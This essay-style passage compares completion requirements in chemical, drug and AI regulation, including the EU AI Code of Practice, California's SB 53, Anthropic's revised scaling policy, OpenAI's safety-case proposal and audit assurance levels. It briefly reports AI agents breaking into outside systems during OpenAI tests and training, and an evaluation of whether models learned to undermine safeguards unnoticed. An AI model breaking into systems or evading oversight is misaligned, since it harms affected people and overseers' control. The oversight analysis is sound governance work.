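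### Chemicals with a production limit

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it can issue an order that allows production with restrictions. Some orders cap the total volume the company can produce before it submits particular studies.

A volume limit controls exposure better than a deadline. Suppose a company expects to make 20 tonnes of a chemical in the first year, 60 in the second and 180 in the third. With three years to finish a toxicity test, it would make 260 tonnes before anybody saw the result. With a limit of 100 tonnes in total, it would have to finish the test by early in the third year or stop production. If the company never reached 100 tonnes, the test might never happen, but exposure would stay low.

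The company also has no reason to delay the test, because production stays limited if it does nothing. The EPA does not have to prove that the chemical is dangerous, and nobody has to take a product away from customers who already depend on it.

Such an order protects people only from what it covers. In 2009 the EPA issued one to DuPont for GenX, a substance used to make non-stick coatings, requiring tests and tight control of releases. Researchers later found GenX in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, which supplies drinking water. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's factory, said that much of it was a by-product of a different process, which the order did not cover.

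### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with those duties. A developer that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but has to show this in some other way.

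Under the Code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This comes close to a written list of gaps, because the AI Office learns which assumptions to watch.

The Code also accounts for gaps directly. Developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept and must leave a safety margin below that limit. The margin should allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. These allowances are sensible, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be, so a developer could leave a factor of ten or almost nothing.

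If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report with its main reasons for going ahead, and the full report up to 15 working days later. The model can be in public use for those three weeks while the AI Office still lacks the detailed evidence. The delay is short compared with those for medicines, but it is long enough for the developer to publish the model's weights, which it cannot take back.

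The EU GPAI Code of Practice is more specific than most AI rules about who is responsible for managing risk. It requires developers to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

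The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days of revenue), whichever is higher.

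The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

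A developer could try to get around the acceptance limits by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from models already on the market. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told companies in July 2026 that they could rely on such arguments only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

### State laws in America

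California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but these laws mainly require developers to disclose their risk evaluation work, not to complete it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

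A developer can meet these duties with a poor assessment as long as it describes the assessment honestly. The law does not require the developer to list what the assessment left out, set a date for filling the gaps, or hold back a release. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company just above that threshold takes in about every 18 hours.

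New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the other two laws, Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, starting in 2028. These audits only compare a company with its own plan, so they will not count a gap against the company if the plan leaves it out.

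Outsiders also often cannot tell who inside a company is responsible. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's public documents by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, or with the job of assessing catastrophic risk and reporting on it every quarter. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was finished, but no public document named anyone who could withdraw that approval. The companies may have assigned these roles privately, but a regulator or journalist who wanted to know why a report was late would not know whom to ask.

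### What developers have promised

In 2023 several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, with no deadline and no penalty for failing to do so. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. The companies may have done the tests before release, but outsiders could not check them until people were already using the products.

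Anthropic had gone further than its competitors by committing, in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

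The new policy replaced the pledge with a safety roadmap and reports every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Of the five parts, Anthropic improved the written record and the schedule but removed the consequence.

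The case for the change is reasonable. If one company stops while its competitors continue, the danger from their models remains, and the company that stopped may lose its influence over how the industry develops. Anthropic might also have broken the pledge under pressure, and an honest plan is more useful to outsiders than a promise that nobody will keep. But the same case could be made against almost any safeguard that slows a company down. The episode shows that a consequence for missing work is weak if those responsible for the work can cancel the consequence.

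OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems during tests and training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

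OpenAI's proposal applies its main checks while the model is still in training, whereas most of the other regimes apply theirs when a product reaches the public.

The proposal described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, includes all five parts in some form. One team writes the safety case, and someone outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm within a set time. OpenAI should also be ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery undermines the safety case.

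The automatic stop is the strongest of these measures, because it works even if everybody is busy or reluctant to intervene. The vetoes are weaker, since all three people who hold them work for the company and may share its interest in finishing the run. Under the proposal, developers should also consider how complete their account of the remaining risk is. thezvi calls the proposal a good list of aims but still worries that it relies on listing risks one by one.

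By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

### Outside evaluators and assurance levels

The value of an independent check depends on the evaluators' access and freedom to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice if models tried.

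Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms usefully let readers see where information is missing, but thezvi argues that Apollo's access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

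Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR's staff have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with METR, except in some categories such as the design of the models. These exceptions may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but a new design can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and METR would have to assess that risk without full information about the design.

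Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditors can do | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly assess a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
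| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the best current practice. The levels measure how far to trust an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit can find serious weaknesses. Even an AAL-4 audit, which guards against deception, could miss a danger that neither the company nor the auditors had thought of.

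Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If auditors tested a model without internet access, for example, their finding would lapse when the developer gave the model access. This would give the developer a reason to arrange a new audit, much as a chemical company has a reason to finish its tests before it reaches the production limit.

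Auditors who depend on a company for future work may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Acting first and checking later

Taken together, these regimes differ most in what happens if the missing work does not arrive:

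| Regime | Date or step | Independent check | If the work does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for a new US reactor | Loading fuel, then every four years | Peer reviewers and the NRC | The NRC can take enforcement action |
| Accelerated approval | Dates set for each trial | The FDA | The drug stays on sale until the FDA withdraws it |
| Chemical order with a volume limit | A set amount of production | The EPA | Production stays limited |
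| EU Code | Release, or up to 15 working days later | The AI Office and often outside evaluators | The AI Office can demand changes or impose a fine |
| California's SB 53 | Release | None required | The state can seek a penalty |
| OpenAI's training proposal | Before a run starts or continues | Internal dissent, with access for auditors | Senior staff can stop the run |

Critics object that completion requirements let people act first and check later. A regulator that would otherwise have refused an incomplete application may accept it because the applicant has promised more evidence. If that evidence is late or weak, the regulator will have lowered its standard for approval.

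Experience with medicines supports much of this objection. More than a third of the cancer drug uses that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed had been withdrawn or were still undecided after a median of more than six years, and fewer than half had shown a benefit that patients would notice. Patients took drugs with side effects, and some may have passed over better treatments. Early approval also made the confirmatory trials harder to run.

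But the same record includes 20 uses where the drug did help, and waiting for full trials would have kept it from many patients who could not wait. The FDA has also become quicker to correct its mistakes. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period they studied. These results are a reason to require that trials start before approval, to decide beforehand what result would be good enough, and to make withdrawal quick, but they do not show that the FDA should have refused every early approval.

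The case for acting before the evidence is complete is weaker for AI models than for cancer drugs. A patient with advanced cancer can discuss the uncertainty with a doctor, and takes most of the risk in the hope of benefiting. The people whose records were held behind the Australian Medicare portal had no say in whether OpenAI ran its agent. The FDA can also take a drug off the market, but a developer cannot undo a break-in.

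A production limit answers the objection better than a deadline because it keeps exposure small until the evidence is available. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a limit on its network access, tools and number of users. The developer could lift this limit only after an outside evaluator had accepted the missing tests. If a single user could cause the full harm, for example with a biological weapon, the tests would have to be completed before any user had access.
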